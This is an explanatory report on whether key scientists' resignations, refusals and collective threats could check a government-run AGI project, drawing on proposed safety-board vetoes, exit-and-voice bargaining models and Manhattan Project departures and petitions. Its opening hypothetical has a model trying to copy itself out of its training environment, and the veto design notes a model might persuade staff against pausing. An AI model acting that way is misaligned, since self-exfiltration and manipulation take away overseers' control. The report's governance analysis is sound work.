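# Resignation and Refusal by Key Scientists as a Last Check on a State AGI Project

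## What is this check, and when would it be needed?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Private companies are the ones trying to build it now. In a state AGI project, a government would run or direct the work through its own laboratories, contractors, or companies under its orders. The project's designers might give a board, an office or an official a formal veto, which is a written power to stop a training run or a deployment. This report examines the check that remains if the veto fails, which is the ability of the project's own scientists to resign or refuse the work.

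Suppose a project is two months into training its largest model. On Tuesday evening, an engineer reports that the model has tried to copy itself out of its training environment. The project's safety board reviews the evidence and votes to halt the run. The president, whose advisers believe a rival state is only a few months behind, overrides the board's veto and orders the project to continue. If the project still relies on people to restart crashed jobs and adjust the run, they have to decide on Wednesday morning whether to do that work.

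Most of the project's staff could resign or refuse to work without much effect. The check depends on the key scientists, the few whose skills or knowledge the project cannot replace quickly.

### Four things the staff could do

An engineer who quits on Wednesday without giving a reason has made a silent resignation. The project loses her labour and knowledge, but nobody outside it learns that the board voted.

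In a public resignation, she leaves and tells Congress, the press or her profession why, as far as the secrecy rules allow. The project loses the same labour, but legislators and judges who had not heard of the override now have a reason to ask about it.

Refusal in place means declining a particular task while staying in the job. For example, a scientist might keep running safety tests but refuse to work on the training run. She keeps her access to the facts and her standing to object, and her managers must decide whether to give the task to somebody else, discipline her or dismiss her.

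A collective threat comes before any of these acts. Several people tell the leadership that they will all resign, or all refuse, unless it withdraws the order. If the threat works, nobody leaves and the public may never hear of it, so it is hard to count how often such threats succeed. Visible resignations come partly from cases where a threat failed or nobody made one.

The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation "exit" and objecting from within it "voice". A silent resignation is exit alone, while a public one combines exit with voice. Refusing to do the work while staying in the job is voice backed by withheld labour. The check does not include sabotage or leaking secret documents, which are usually crimes and which damage or expose the project whatever its leaders decide.

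### The vetoes that would have to fail first

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, drew on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance to work out in some detail what the formal vetoes might look like. She asked how to make such a project less dangerous if it came about, and took no position on whether the US government should centralise AGI development.

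Her design centres on a civilian-led Board of technical experts. Congress would give the Board statutory power to approve or forbid training a large model at a new threshold of computing power, and using a trained model inside the project for specified kinds of research. She also sets checkpoints for each model before the main training begins, after it ends, before anyone uses the model internally, and whenever the project wants to give the model access to more systems, data or computing resources. At each checkpoint, the technical team must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that continuing is acceptably safe, and the project stops unless a supermajority of the Board agrees.

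This would be an unusual amount of power for an American oversight board. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons facilities, can demand access and a reply to its recommendations, but the department may reject them. The closest existing parallel Hastings-Woodhouse finds is the five-member commission that heads the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and sets binding policy on reactor safety.

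Her second veto starts at the bottom. Any member of the technical staff who suspects extreme and imminent danger, however junior, could halt a training run at once. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The staff member tells a designated point of contact, the only intermediary needed to carry out the pause. Senior staff take this duty in turn, and whoever holds it stays away from the model so that the model cannot talk them out of it.
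2. Within about an hour, the person who asked for the pause justifies it to the project's internal compliance and risk monitoring teams.
3. If they find the threat credible, the matter goes within several more hours to the Board and to a designated senior official in the executive branch.
4. The Board decides whether to extend the pause or resume training.

The idea comes partly from Toyota, which lets anyone on a production line pull a cord to stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that a saboteur could misuse the same power by feigning a safety concern, and offers a weaker version in which staff may only request a pause. She would also add a dissent channel through which employees could anonymously get a ruling on a safety dispute.

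The president could also order an immediate halt on his own authority. He would have to go through the same point of contact, because the data centres would have no outside connection for shutting them down remotely. But the Board has the final say on resuming after a staff pause, and only the Board can permit the run to pass a checkpoint. A president who ordered the run to continue on Wednesday morning would be violating an act of Congress.

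He might do it anyway, and the design gives a reason to expect that he would be tempted. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the project may be able to train a very advanced model before anyone can write a watertight safety case for it, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. A Board that did its job would therefore say no, perhaps for months at a time, to an executive who had started the project to win a race. Congress or a court could take the Board's side, but neither is likely to act immediately, and the training run would continue in the meantime.

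The scientists' check is needed only if the Board's vote fails. It would then be the last check inside the project, and no statute grants it. The nearest right in American law is narrow. Hastings-Woodhouse points to *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall*, a 1980 Supreme Court decision under which workers may refuse a task without penalty if they reasonably fear that it will kill or seriously injure them. As she notes, any such right would cover only one contractor's own duties. It would not stop the project, and lawyers would argue over what counts as a reasonable fear of an AI system.

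An executive could also get past the veto without openly overriding it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing the Board much as the government appoints its nuclear safety boards, with the president choosing members and the Senate confirming them. A president with a cooperative Senate might fill the seats with people who would approve the run. The scientists would then face the same training run without a Board vote against it, and each would have to judge the danger alone. Organising a refusal seems harder in that position than in the opening case, where a lawful body has already declared the run unsafe.

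### Three forms of project

What the staff may lawfully do depends on who employs them, and a state AGI project could take at least three forms.

In the first case, the scientists are federal employees or soldiers. The executive employs them, and the order reaches them through a chain of command. Civil servants may resign but not strike, and soldiers cannot quit at will.

The second form is a national laboratory run by a contractor. At Los Alamos, for instance, the government owns the site and sets the mission, while a contractor hires and pays the scientists. The president cannot dismiss them himself, but his officials can press the contractor or withdraw a scientist's security clearance, without which she cannot see classified information or do her job. Protection for those who speak up also varies with employment status. Some agencies open their existing dissent channels only to direct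 government employees. Contractors' staff have their own whistleblower law, which covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that a warning about an AI risk of uncertain size and timing would meet that test.

The third form is a private company working under a government contract or under government orders. Its scientists are ordinary employees, and its managers stand between them and the president, so a chief executive could refuse before any engineer had to. The Defense Production Act may limit how far a company can refuse. Hastings-Woodhouse reads the Act as allowing the executive branch to compel companies to accept contracts it considers necessary for national defence, and to control the distribution of essential supplies and services. She suggests that the government could use the second power to take up so much computing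 capacity that nobody outside the project could train a frontier model. She says it is contested whether the government could do this without the approval of Congress or the courts.

Such a monopoly would both weaken and strengthen the scientists' position. A scientist who left would have no rival American laboratory in which to continue the same work. But the project would find few replacements, because it might already have absorbed many or even most of the people who used to work at the AI companies.

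### How things stand in late 2026

The United States has no publicly known state AGI project. A classified one could exist and leave little trace in public documents. However, the official proposal for such a project is public, and so are several programs that people might mistake for one.

The proposal dates from November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, published its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The report's first recommendation is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report. It recommends two specific measures, neither of which is a safety check. Congress should give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre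 companies, and the money to pay for them. The defence secretary should give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the highest priority in the defence procurement system, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders ahead of others. Despite the reference to the Manhattan Project, the report describes something closest to the third form, with companies doing the work under contract.

Congress does not have to follow this advice. It often does not act on the commission's recommendations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations*. The first item on the commission's 2025 list was a different idea, a single agency for export controls and sanctions.

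Since then, the government has mostly adopted and tested AI that companies build. An executive order known as the Genesis Mission directs the Energy Department and several science agencies to use AI in their research. Long (2025) reported in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives* that 24 technology companies sent representatives to the first official meeting on it. According to Nextgov's *Inside the White House meeting on its AI Genesis Mission* (2025), OpenAI used the occasion to draw attention to its earlier work with the nuclear weapons laboratories, which run its models on their own supercomputers. These contractor-run laboratories therefore use company models, but as tools for science.

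The Pentagon's part looks similar. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Rocco describes an instruction to adopt advanced models faster and from several vendors. Congress also required the defense secretary to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by April 2026, with senior Pentagon officials and the deputy heads of the armed services as members. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to develop cybersecurity standards and ways of evaluating advanced systems, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

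The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, is a task force that coordinates federal policy, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its name suggests a state project more than any other body's does, but "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. The four report to the president and his chief of staff. The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day term (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026), so the term ends in mid-February 2027.

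The work of Trump's AI task force so far consists of studies and procedures. At the first meeting, the members commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers and agreed to develop ways for AI companies to warn the government of breaches and other failures. They discussed no new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The charter reportedly has them examine whether the law should require such warnings. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Clayton told CNBC the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would handle enforcement if a company does wrong. The Justice Department has since announced a separate Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate prosecutions and civil cases.

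The published accounts mention no power for the Force to build a model or to stop anyone else from building one. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that it had no durable strategy backed by congressional authorisation (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Hastings-Woodhouse's Board would also need congressional authorisation, and a state project put together from the present arrangements would start without it. Clayton has already stated the premise on which a president might override such a board: "The risk of not being first is high" (Townhall, *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar*, 2026).

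## What gives a threat to leave or refuse its force?

Albert Hirschman wrote *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) partly to get his fellow economists to take voice (speaking up) seriously, and political scientists to notice exit (leaving). He objected to Milton Friedman's argument that parents should be able to express their views of a school directly, by moving their children to another one, instead of struggling through "cumbrous political channels". Hirschman replied that stating a view is the direct way to express it.

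The possibility of exit strengthens voice, because a manager can safely ignore a complaint from someone who has nowhere else to go. But if leaving is easy, the people who would have complained may simply leave. When dissatisfied parents take their children out of a public school, its officials lose their most persistent critics and may be glad of it. Hirschman described the relation as hydraulic, since pressure released through exit no longer drives voice. In an AGI project, the engineer most alarmed by a model's attempt to copy itself may be the first to go, leaving less worried colleagues to handle the next order. Hirschman's third term, loyalty, is the attachment that keeps such a person inside and arguing when she could leave.

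### How good should the outside option be?

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns Hirschman's informal argument into a game between a government and a citizen. The government has taken something from the citizen that both value at 1. She can leave, object, or put up with the loss, and objecting is itself a burden. If she objects, the government either gives back what it took or ignores her, in which case she chooses again between leaving and staying.

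Suppose the citizen is a key scientist and the executive has ordered her to continue a training run that the safety board has voted to halt. Putting up with the order is worth 0 to her, getting it withdrawn is worth 1, and objecting costs 0.3. Suppose also that the executive would rather withdraw the order than lose her. What happens depends on her outside option, meaning what she can do and earn after leaving:

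- If leaving is worth −0.2 to her, she will stay whatever happens. The executive knows this and would ignore an objection, so she makes none.
- If leaving is worth 0.5, she would go if the executive ignored her. She objects, the executive withdraws the order, and she ends up with 0.7.
- If leaving is worth 0.8, she goes at once without objecting, because even a successful objection would bring her only 0.7. The executive would have given way, but she never asked.

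The last case is a numerical example of Hirschman's argument that the option to leave can weaken people's efforts to change an organization from within. An outside option gives a scientist leverage only if it is good enough to make her threat believable, but a very good one may tempt her to leave without using that leverage.

In this game, the government gives way only if the citizen has a credible threat to exit and the government depends on her. If it values what it took at least as much as her loyalty, it ignores her however good her alternatives are. Clark and colleagues define exit broadly, as any way of denying the government loyalty, including working less. Refusing to work while staying in the job would therefore count, which matters for a soldier or anyone else who cannot lawfully resign.

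Their result may understate what people can do when leaving is hard. In the game, the citizens can already act together, so it leaves out how being unable to leave can help them do so. People who expect to work together for years get to know and trust one another, and a bad order that nobody can escape gives all of them a reason to resist it. The staff of a project that monopolised AGI work would have poor outside options but strong reasons to organise. Their leverage would still depend on their willingness to stop work.

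### A condition for giving way

In Clark and colleagues' game, the government knows whether the citizen would leave. A president facing a letter from ten scientists does not, so a simple bargaining condition needs a probability. The executive yields when

probability that the staff carry out the threat × (cost of delay + cost of exposure) > cost of conceding.

Exposure means the hearings, lawsuits and press coverage that follow once outsiders learn of the override. To put everything in one unit, suppose the president measures each bad outcome by how many weeks of delay he would accept to avoid it.

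Suppose ten key scientists threaten to resign unless the project's leader halts the training run for six weeks while the safety board investigates. If they leave, the run will slip by 20 weeks, and he considers the exposure as bad as another 10 weeks of delay, for a total loss of 30 weeks. He should yield if he thinks the chance that they will leave is above 6 ÷ 30, or 20 percent. At 30 percent, refusing has an expected loss of 9 weeks, which is worse than a six-week halt, so he gives way. At 15 percent the expected loss is only 4.5 weeks, so he refuses.

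Either side can try to change these numbers. The president can train replacements beforehand to shorten the delay, or offer large bonuses to make departures less likely. The scientists can ask for less. A two-week halt would mean a loss of 2 for the president, so he should grant it if the probability of departure is above about 7 percent. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats such a case as a division of gains. Exit causes losses, leaders can prevent it by changing policy, and voice gives members a share of what both sides save by avoiding it. So the result may well be a shorter halt or an extra round of tests, with the order otherwise unchanged.

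The condition leaves out at least two things. A president who gives way once may expect another letter next month, which makes conceding less attractive. The letter may also persuade him that the board was right. If he comes to believe that the run could cause a disaster, halting it protects him too, and conceding becomes more attractive. In that case voice works by informing him and needs no threat, although a scientist's willingness to give up her job may be what convinces him that she means it.

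### What a race changes

In a race with a rival state, both the delay and the concession do more harm. Suppose every lost week now does three times as much harm, while exposure does the same harm as before. Conceding then does 18 units of harm and the walkout does 70, so the president yields only if the chance of a walkout is above about 26 percent. The threshold was 20 percent before, so the race has weakened the threat slightly. If the harm from exposure had tripled too, the threshold would still be 20 percent, because multiplying every harm by the same number doesn't change their ratio.

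The result changes more if the president cares most about finishing first. We can model this by keeping the original figures and adding a penalty of 100 for losing the lead. The 20-week walkout would lose a ten-week lead, but the six-week halt would not. Either would lose a four-week lead.

| Situation | Cost of conceding | Cost if the staff leave | President yields above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No race | 6 | 30 | 20% |
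| Every week costs three times as much | 18 | 70 | 26% |
| Finishing first matters, rival ten weeks behind | 6 | 130 | 5% |
| Finishing first matters, rival four weeks behind | 106 | 130 | 82% |

A race can make the threat much stronger or nearly useless, depending on whether the halt that the staff demand is shorter than the project's lead. If the rival is ten weeks behind, a short halt loses the president little and removes the risk of a ruinous walkout. But if the lead is only four weeks and the halt would outlast it, he expects to lose the lead by conceding, so he may as well gamble that the scientists are bluffing. These numbers are invented, but the reversal does not depend on their exact size. This suggests that staff in a close race should ask for a halt shorter than the lead, or for a safeguard that does not stop the run.

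The president's response to such a threat depends partly on how large he believes the project's lead over its rival is. Advisers who exaggerate the rival's progress would therefore stiffen his resistance as effectively as real progress would. The same exaggeration might also discourage scientists from leaving, since a researcher is less likely to go if she thinks her departure would hand victory to a worse government.

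### Making the threat believable

Most of the staff's difficulty is in convincing the president that they would carry out their threat. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture given in 1959, Ellsberg (1968) observed that threats are generally hard to believe because carrying them out harms the person who made them. A scientist who resigns loses her salary, her access to the work and any further chance to influence it. The president can reasonably wonder whether she will resign once the threat has failed and resigning can no longer change his mind.

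Ellsberg listed four ways to make a threat plausible. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, stake something he will lose if he backs down, leave the other side unsure what it would be rational for him to do, or seem irrational. The first two suit scientists best. They could submit resignations that take effect on a set date unless the president withdraws the order, though this binds them only if they cannot easily take the resignations back. Or they could promise their colleagues in writing that they will resign, so that they would lose their reputation if they stayed. Seeming irrational would be a poor choice for people whose case rests on their technical judgement.

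Timing also affects how likely a threat is to work. If staff announce in advance that they will not work on any run the board has forbidden, the president can comply by leaving the board's decision in place, and he need not admit that the announcement influenced him. Once he has ordered the run, the same staff must get him to reverse himself in front of his advisers, which seems harder.

### Why willing people may not move

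In practice, each of the ten scientists has to decide without knowing what the others will do, and a lone refuser is easy to dismiss. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) studies this kind of decision, using riots as its main illustration and strikes as another application. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before she will, so someone with a threshold of 0 will act alone. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher strike thresholds than those with it. By the same reasoning, a researcher whose visa depends on her job would probably wait for more colleagues to act than would someone with savings and a standing offer elsewhere.

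His best-known example has 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody joins after seeing only one rioter. The riot ends with one participant, although the two crowds are almost identical.

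In general, if F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) is the share who have acted by time t, then the share who have acted by the next step is r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]. The process stops when a step adds nobody new.

The same sensitivity appears when thresholds follow a bell curve instead of being evenly spaced. Under Granovetter's rule, if 100 people have an average threshold of 25, a standard deviation of 12 produces about four participants, while 13 produces all 100. The average willingness to act is the same in both groups, but the second has a few more people with low thresholds, and they set off the rest.

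A manager at an AGI project might be able to prevent a walkout without changing most people's minds, by promoting, transferring or dismissing one low-threshold scientist, someone who would walk out even if few others did. A failed protest is therefore poor evidence that the staff agreed with the order. Granovetter warned against inferring what individuals want from what the group does.

Collecting signatures privately could get round the gap in his second crowd. All 100 members have a threshold of 99 or lower, so each would act if the other 99 did, but they get stuck because they move one at a time. A trusted colleague could collect signatures for a joint letter in private and release it only after enough people had signed to meet every signatory's threshold. A collective threat organised this way could succeed where open, one-by-one refusal stopped at a single person. The organiser would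 need to reach people without the management finding out, and the signatories would have to believe her count.

A sudden shock can have some of the same effect by changing everyone's expectations at once. Overriding a lawful board might be such a shock, since every scientist would hear of it and could guess that the others had too. A slow erosion of the safety rules provides no single event that they would all notice together.

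### Why a few people can matter more than many

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has judged that ten people might be enough to stop a project. Whether they could depends partly on how the project's tasks fit together. The economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" production function (1993) is one reason to take the idea seriously. Kremer named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, despite the shuttle's vast number of sound parts.

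Kremer gave each worker a quality, q, which is the share of a product's value that survives that worker's performance of a task. A q of 1 is perfect work. He then multiplied the qualities instead of adding them. Leaving out capital and scale, a project with n tasks produces

output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

If ten people each do one task with a q of 0.99, output is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90 percent of the maximum. If one specialist leaves and her replacement has a q of only 0.5, output falls to about 46 percent. If all ten leave but the project replaces each of them with someone whose q is 0.98, output is still about 82 percent. Losing one person whom the project cannot adequately replace therefore does far more damage than losing a whole team and hiring people who are almost as good.

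The same arithmetic limits what a second key departure adds. If two specialists leave and both replacements perform at 0.5, output falls to about 23 percent. The first departure lowers output by 45 points and the second by only 23, because less output remains to lose. Further signatures on a resignation letter may therefore matter less for their effect on output than for making the threat more credible, helping colleagues past their thresholds and attracting outside attention.

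It is uncertain how closely AI research resembles Kremer's chain. A poor replacement on a training run may cause a delay that the project can make up later, whereas the damage from a failed seal is immediate and cannot be undone. A prudent manager will also train two people for every critical task, which removes most of the leverage either would have. Kremer's function describes a project that has failed to do this, or one that needs a skill so rare that only one person has it.

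### What researchers have said they would do

The best-known surveys that could help estimate how many people would refuse predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and are now mainly of historical interest. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues of 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The respondents overwhelmingly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons but objected much less to other military uses, particularly logistics.

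In a survey published in 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked 160 AI professionals in American industry about working with the Defense Department. More felt positive than negative about projects the department funded. The two surveys are compatible, since one asked academics and others about particular uses of AI, including weapons, while the other asked industry staff about a funder with a wide range of projects.

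We can learn little from either about a scientist whose president has just overruled a safety board. She would be objecting to the danger of the system, and she probably has no objection to military work. People who refuse defence work on principle are unlikely to join a state AGI project, so its staff would be more willing to do it than the profession as a whole.

There are also good reasons to expect people to act differently from what they say in a survey. People risk nothing by saying they would resign. A questionnaire describes the objectionable project plainly, whereas an engineer in a laboratory may only be ordered to restart a crashed job, as she did last week without a thought. Most importantly, respondents answer alone. An honest "I would refuse" may mean "I would refuse if thirty others did", and Granovetter's second crowd shows how 100 such people can produce only one refusal.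 The error can also run the other way, since someone who says she would stay might leave after watching forty colleagues go.

A more useful survey would ask each person on a project's staff how many colleagues would have to refuse before they would refuse too. It would also report the key scientists' answers separately, because a willing majority can achieve little if the few people the project cannot replace would all refuse only after many others had.

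### Five conditions

Taken together, these arguments give five conditions under which a threat to leave or refuse should have force. The historical cases can test them.

1. **The staff are hard to replace.** Otherwise their departure causes little delay.
2. **They can coordinate.** They need some way to learn what their colleagues would do, preferably before anyone has to act alone.
3. **They have an outside option.** It must make leaving bearable, though an excellent one may draw people out before they have tried to change anything.
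4. **Others can see what they do.** Colleagues who see a refusal may join it, and legislators, judges or the public can add the cost of exposure.
5. **They act before the work is finished.** A scientist who resigns after the last training run takes away labour that the project no longer needs.

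## What did scientists' conditions, departures and petitions achieve in the Manhattan Project?

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, is the nearest historical parallel to a state AGI project. The army ran it in secret and depended on civilian physicists whom it could not easily replace. In early 1943 some of them set conditions for joining, and they got most of what they wanted. At the end of 1944 one man left because he no longer believed in the purpose of the work, and in July 1945 seventy people signed a petition to the president. Neither the departure nor the petition had a visible effect on the bomb or its use.

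### Conditions set before joining

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the army, wanted the scientists designing the bomb at Los Alamos, New Mexico, to work in uniform in a military laboratory. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist he had chosen to direct it, agreed at first. But most scientists doing defence research at the time worked for universities under government contract and did not want to join the army, according to Seidel's *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*.

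Oppenheimer badly needed physicists. Other wartime laboratories, including the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which was developing radar, had already taken many of the country's nuclear physicists. In a letter about recruiting, Oppenheimer (1942) named three physicists he wanted, among them Robert Bacher of Cornell, and wrote that nobody already on the project had their qualifications. Of the men he had approached, only Bacher had agreed to come by January 1943.

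On 30 January Bacher and Isidor Rabi, the Radiation Laboratory's deputy director, met Oppenheimer in a New York hotel. Bacher asked who would have final authority over the new laboratory. He later recalled that it took some time to get an answer, and that he and Rabi were "horrified" to learn that the scientists would be army officers. They predicted friction and poor morale, but their more important objection was that a military superior could settle any issue with an order that the whole laboratory would have to follow. They were thinking mainly of scientific decisions, but officers also cannot resign at will, so the plan would have removed the check that this report examines.

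Oppenheimer took their objections to James Conant, Harvard's president and one of the project's scientific overseers. He warned that if the army insisted on its plan, "the solidarity of the physicists" would cost him the men from MIT, and many who had already agreed to come would reconsider. This collective threat was probably more believable coming from Oppenheimer than from the physicists themselves, because he had accepted the military plan and had nothing to gain by exaggerating the opposition to it.

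The army conceded within four weeks, at least on paper. *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (Groves and Conant, 1943) divided the work into two periods. During the early experiments the laboratory would be "on a strictly civilian basis", under a contract with the University of California. Once large-scale and dangerous work began, no earlier than 1 January 1944, the scientific staff would be commissioned officers, though nobody who had joined as a civilian would have to accept a commission. Groves and Conant allowed Oppenheimer to show the letter to recruits, and he used it to hire across the country.

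Groves had conceded a delay and a right to leave, but he still planned a military laboratory. Bacher took the job on those terms, and his letter of acceptance was also his resignation, effective on the day the laboratory became military. Forty years later, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert Bacher's Interview* (1983), the historian Martin Sherwin suggested to him that he had threatened to walk out if he ever had to put on a uniform. Bacher replied that he had made no threat, because he had already handed in his resignation. This is close to the first of Ellsberg's ways to make a threat plausible, since Bacher would have had to withdraw his letter to stay in a military laboratory.

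Bacher never had to leave, because Los Alamos never became a military laboratory. OSTI's *Establishing Los Alamos*, the Energy Department's own account, confirms this. Groves did not raise the idea again, even after January 1944 had passed and the dangerous work had begun. The army sent drafted technicians to Los Alamos, but the civilian scientists stayed civilians. Bacher remained until January 1946, according to Caltech's *Robert F. Bacher*.

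It is less clear why Groves dropped the plan. Bacher credited him with good management and thought he had concluded for himself that a laboratory could not work that way. If so, the threat gave Groves a year to find out that the civilian arrangement worked. There is better evidence that the threat itself influenced him in February 1943, when he gave up something he wanted because Oppenheimer could not otherwise recruit.

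The physicists also asked for something Groves could grant, because they did not question whether to build the bomb or who would decide on its use. A committee made up mostly of military officers kept ultimate authority over the laboratory, and the secrecy rules remained. Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, challenged one of those rules, Groves's policy of compartmentation, soon after he arrived. He resigned over the policy, which Groves was still enforcing in 1945.

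The physicists also had an unusually good alternative in radar research, since nobody could easily accuse those who chose it of shirking the war. Rabi turned down a post at Los Alamos and stayed with radar, though he consulted for the laboratory, and Felix Bloch left Los Alamos to work on radar. Only 15 of the 33 physicists Oppenheimer set out to recruit came, so Groves had good reason to believe that others would stay away.

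### One man leaves

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, began working on the bomb in Liverpool because he feared Germany would build one. He thought an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using his. In January 1944 he joined the British team led by the physicist James Chadwick at Los Alamos.

In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat described how he lost faith in this reasoning. He was living with the Chadwicks in March 1944 when Groves came to dinner and remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing most of the fighting against Germany. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr told Rotblat that he expected an arms race after the war. Rotblat also saw how much money and labour the Americans needed, and came to doubt that Germany could match it while fighting on two fronts.

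In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* (1989), Rotblat said the deciding moment came in October 1944, when Chadwick told him that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans were not working on a bomb. Sherwin, again the interviewer, questioned the date because the American team investigating German research had not yet found direct evidence of this, but Rotblat was certain of the date. A 2005 note in The New York Review of Books, by someone who had corresponded with him, also attributes his departure to the news about Germany and not to Groves's remark.

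When Chadwick asked for Rotblat's release, the head of intelligence at Los Alamos showed him a thick dossier accusing Rotblat of planning to return to England and then parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. The only true part was that Rotblat had been visiting a woman in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against the security rules. Agents had invented conversations around these visits and supplied dates, many of which Rotblat could disprove. The intelligence chief admitted that the dossier was worthless, but he still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. According to The New York Review of Books, security officials threatened to arrest him if he did. He and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland, which was also true. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

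Nothing suggests that his departure delayed the bomb. He had been measuring the gamma rays that accompany fission, which was useful work but not one of the problems holding the project up. The laboratory tested its first bomb less than seven months after he left.

In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) publicly explained for the first time why he had left. The order to keep quiet explains his silence at Los Alamos, but hardly his silence over the next forty years, much of which he spent campaigning openly against nuclear weapons. He told Sherwin that he had simply not wanted to discuss it. He wrote the article only because John Holdren, an editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, made it a condition of doing him a favour.

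*Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary of Rotblat, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. This may be right, but it is hard to check. Rotblat's colleagues thought he had left because of his wife, and another scientist who cited family reasons for leaving could also have had moral objections.

### Why the others stayed

Rotblat asked colleagues why they stayed, both before he decided to leave and long afterwards. Most often, they said they were curious whether the calculations were right and thought the argument about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives in the war with Japan. Some agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral scruples about the work and were content to leave the decision to others.

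Robert Wilson, who led the laboratory's research division, did have scruples. He had been a pacifist before the war. In early 1945 (he could not remember the month), he put up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget", meaning the bomb. Oppenheimer warned him that he would get into trouble with the security officers. Wilson held the meeting anyway, as he recalled in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview* (1982). About twenty people came to the cyclotron building to discuss why they were still making a bomb when Germany was nearly defeated.

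Oppenheimer also came, and dominated the discussion. He pointed out that delegates would soon meet in San Francisco to found the United Nations, and that they might design the peace badly if they didn't know atomic bombs were possible. Wilson and his colleagues also suspected that the army would keep the bomb secret after the war unless somebody had demonstrated it dramatically. They left agreeing that they should build and demonstrate the bomb. Wilson later called this a "rationalization".

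Everyone at the meeting wanted a demonstration, which depended on their work. They could have demanded that the government promise one, but nobody proposed stopping work until it did. Oppenheimer had given them a moral reason to finish the bomb but no assurance about how the army would use it, and they may not have seen the need for one. In the documentary *Day After Trinity*, Wilson described a wartime "patriotic fever" and said people would have done anything necessary to get on with the war.

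Rotblat's enforced silence may have mattered here. He had run experiments on the cyclotron in the building where Wilson's group met a few weeks or months after he left. In Granovetter's terms, Rotblat had a threshold of 0, meaning that he would act alone. Someone at the meeting might have had a threshold of 1, meaning that they would refuse once one other person had, but as far as they knew, nobody had refused.

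Wilson's regret came later. In *The Day after Trinity* he remembered feeling so ill after Hiroshima that he thought he would vomit. He gave up his security clearance at the end of the war and never worked on bombs again. Robert Oppenheimer's brother, Frank, said in the same film that it would have been good to stop after Germany surrendered. Both were speaking decades later, knowing what the bomb had done. Wilson's wife remembered him as euphoric on the day of the German surrender, throwing garbage cans around at a party.

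### The Chicago petition

The most organised objection came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had built the first nuclear reactor and worked out how to make and purify plutonium. By 1945 most of that work was done, and its scientists had time to think about the consequences. Leo Szilard, the laboratory's chief physicist, had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and helped persuade the American government to start the project. In the spring of 1945 he took a memorandum to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, but Byrnes refused to pass it on to President Truman.

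In June a committee chaired by the physicist James Franck, with Szilard as a member, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on Japan. The Franck Report went to Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who were advising the government on the bomb. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), they replied, "We see no acceptable alternative to direct military use." Their reply let officials who wanted to use the bomb cite the advice of four eminent physicists, and it meant the Chicago group could no longer claim to speak for scientists as a whole.

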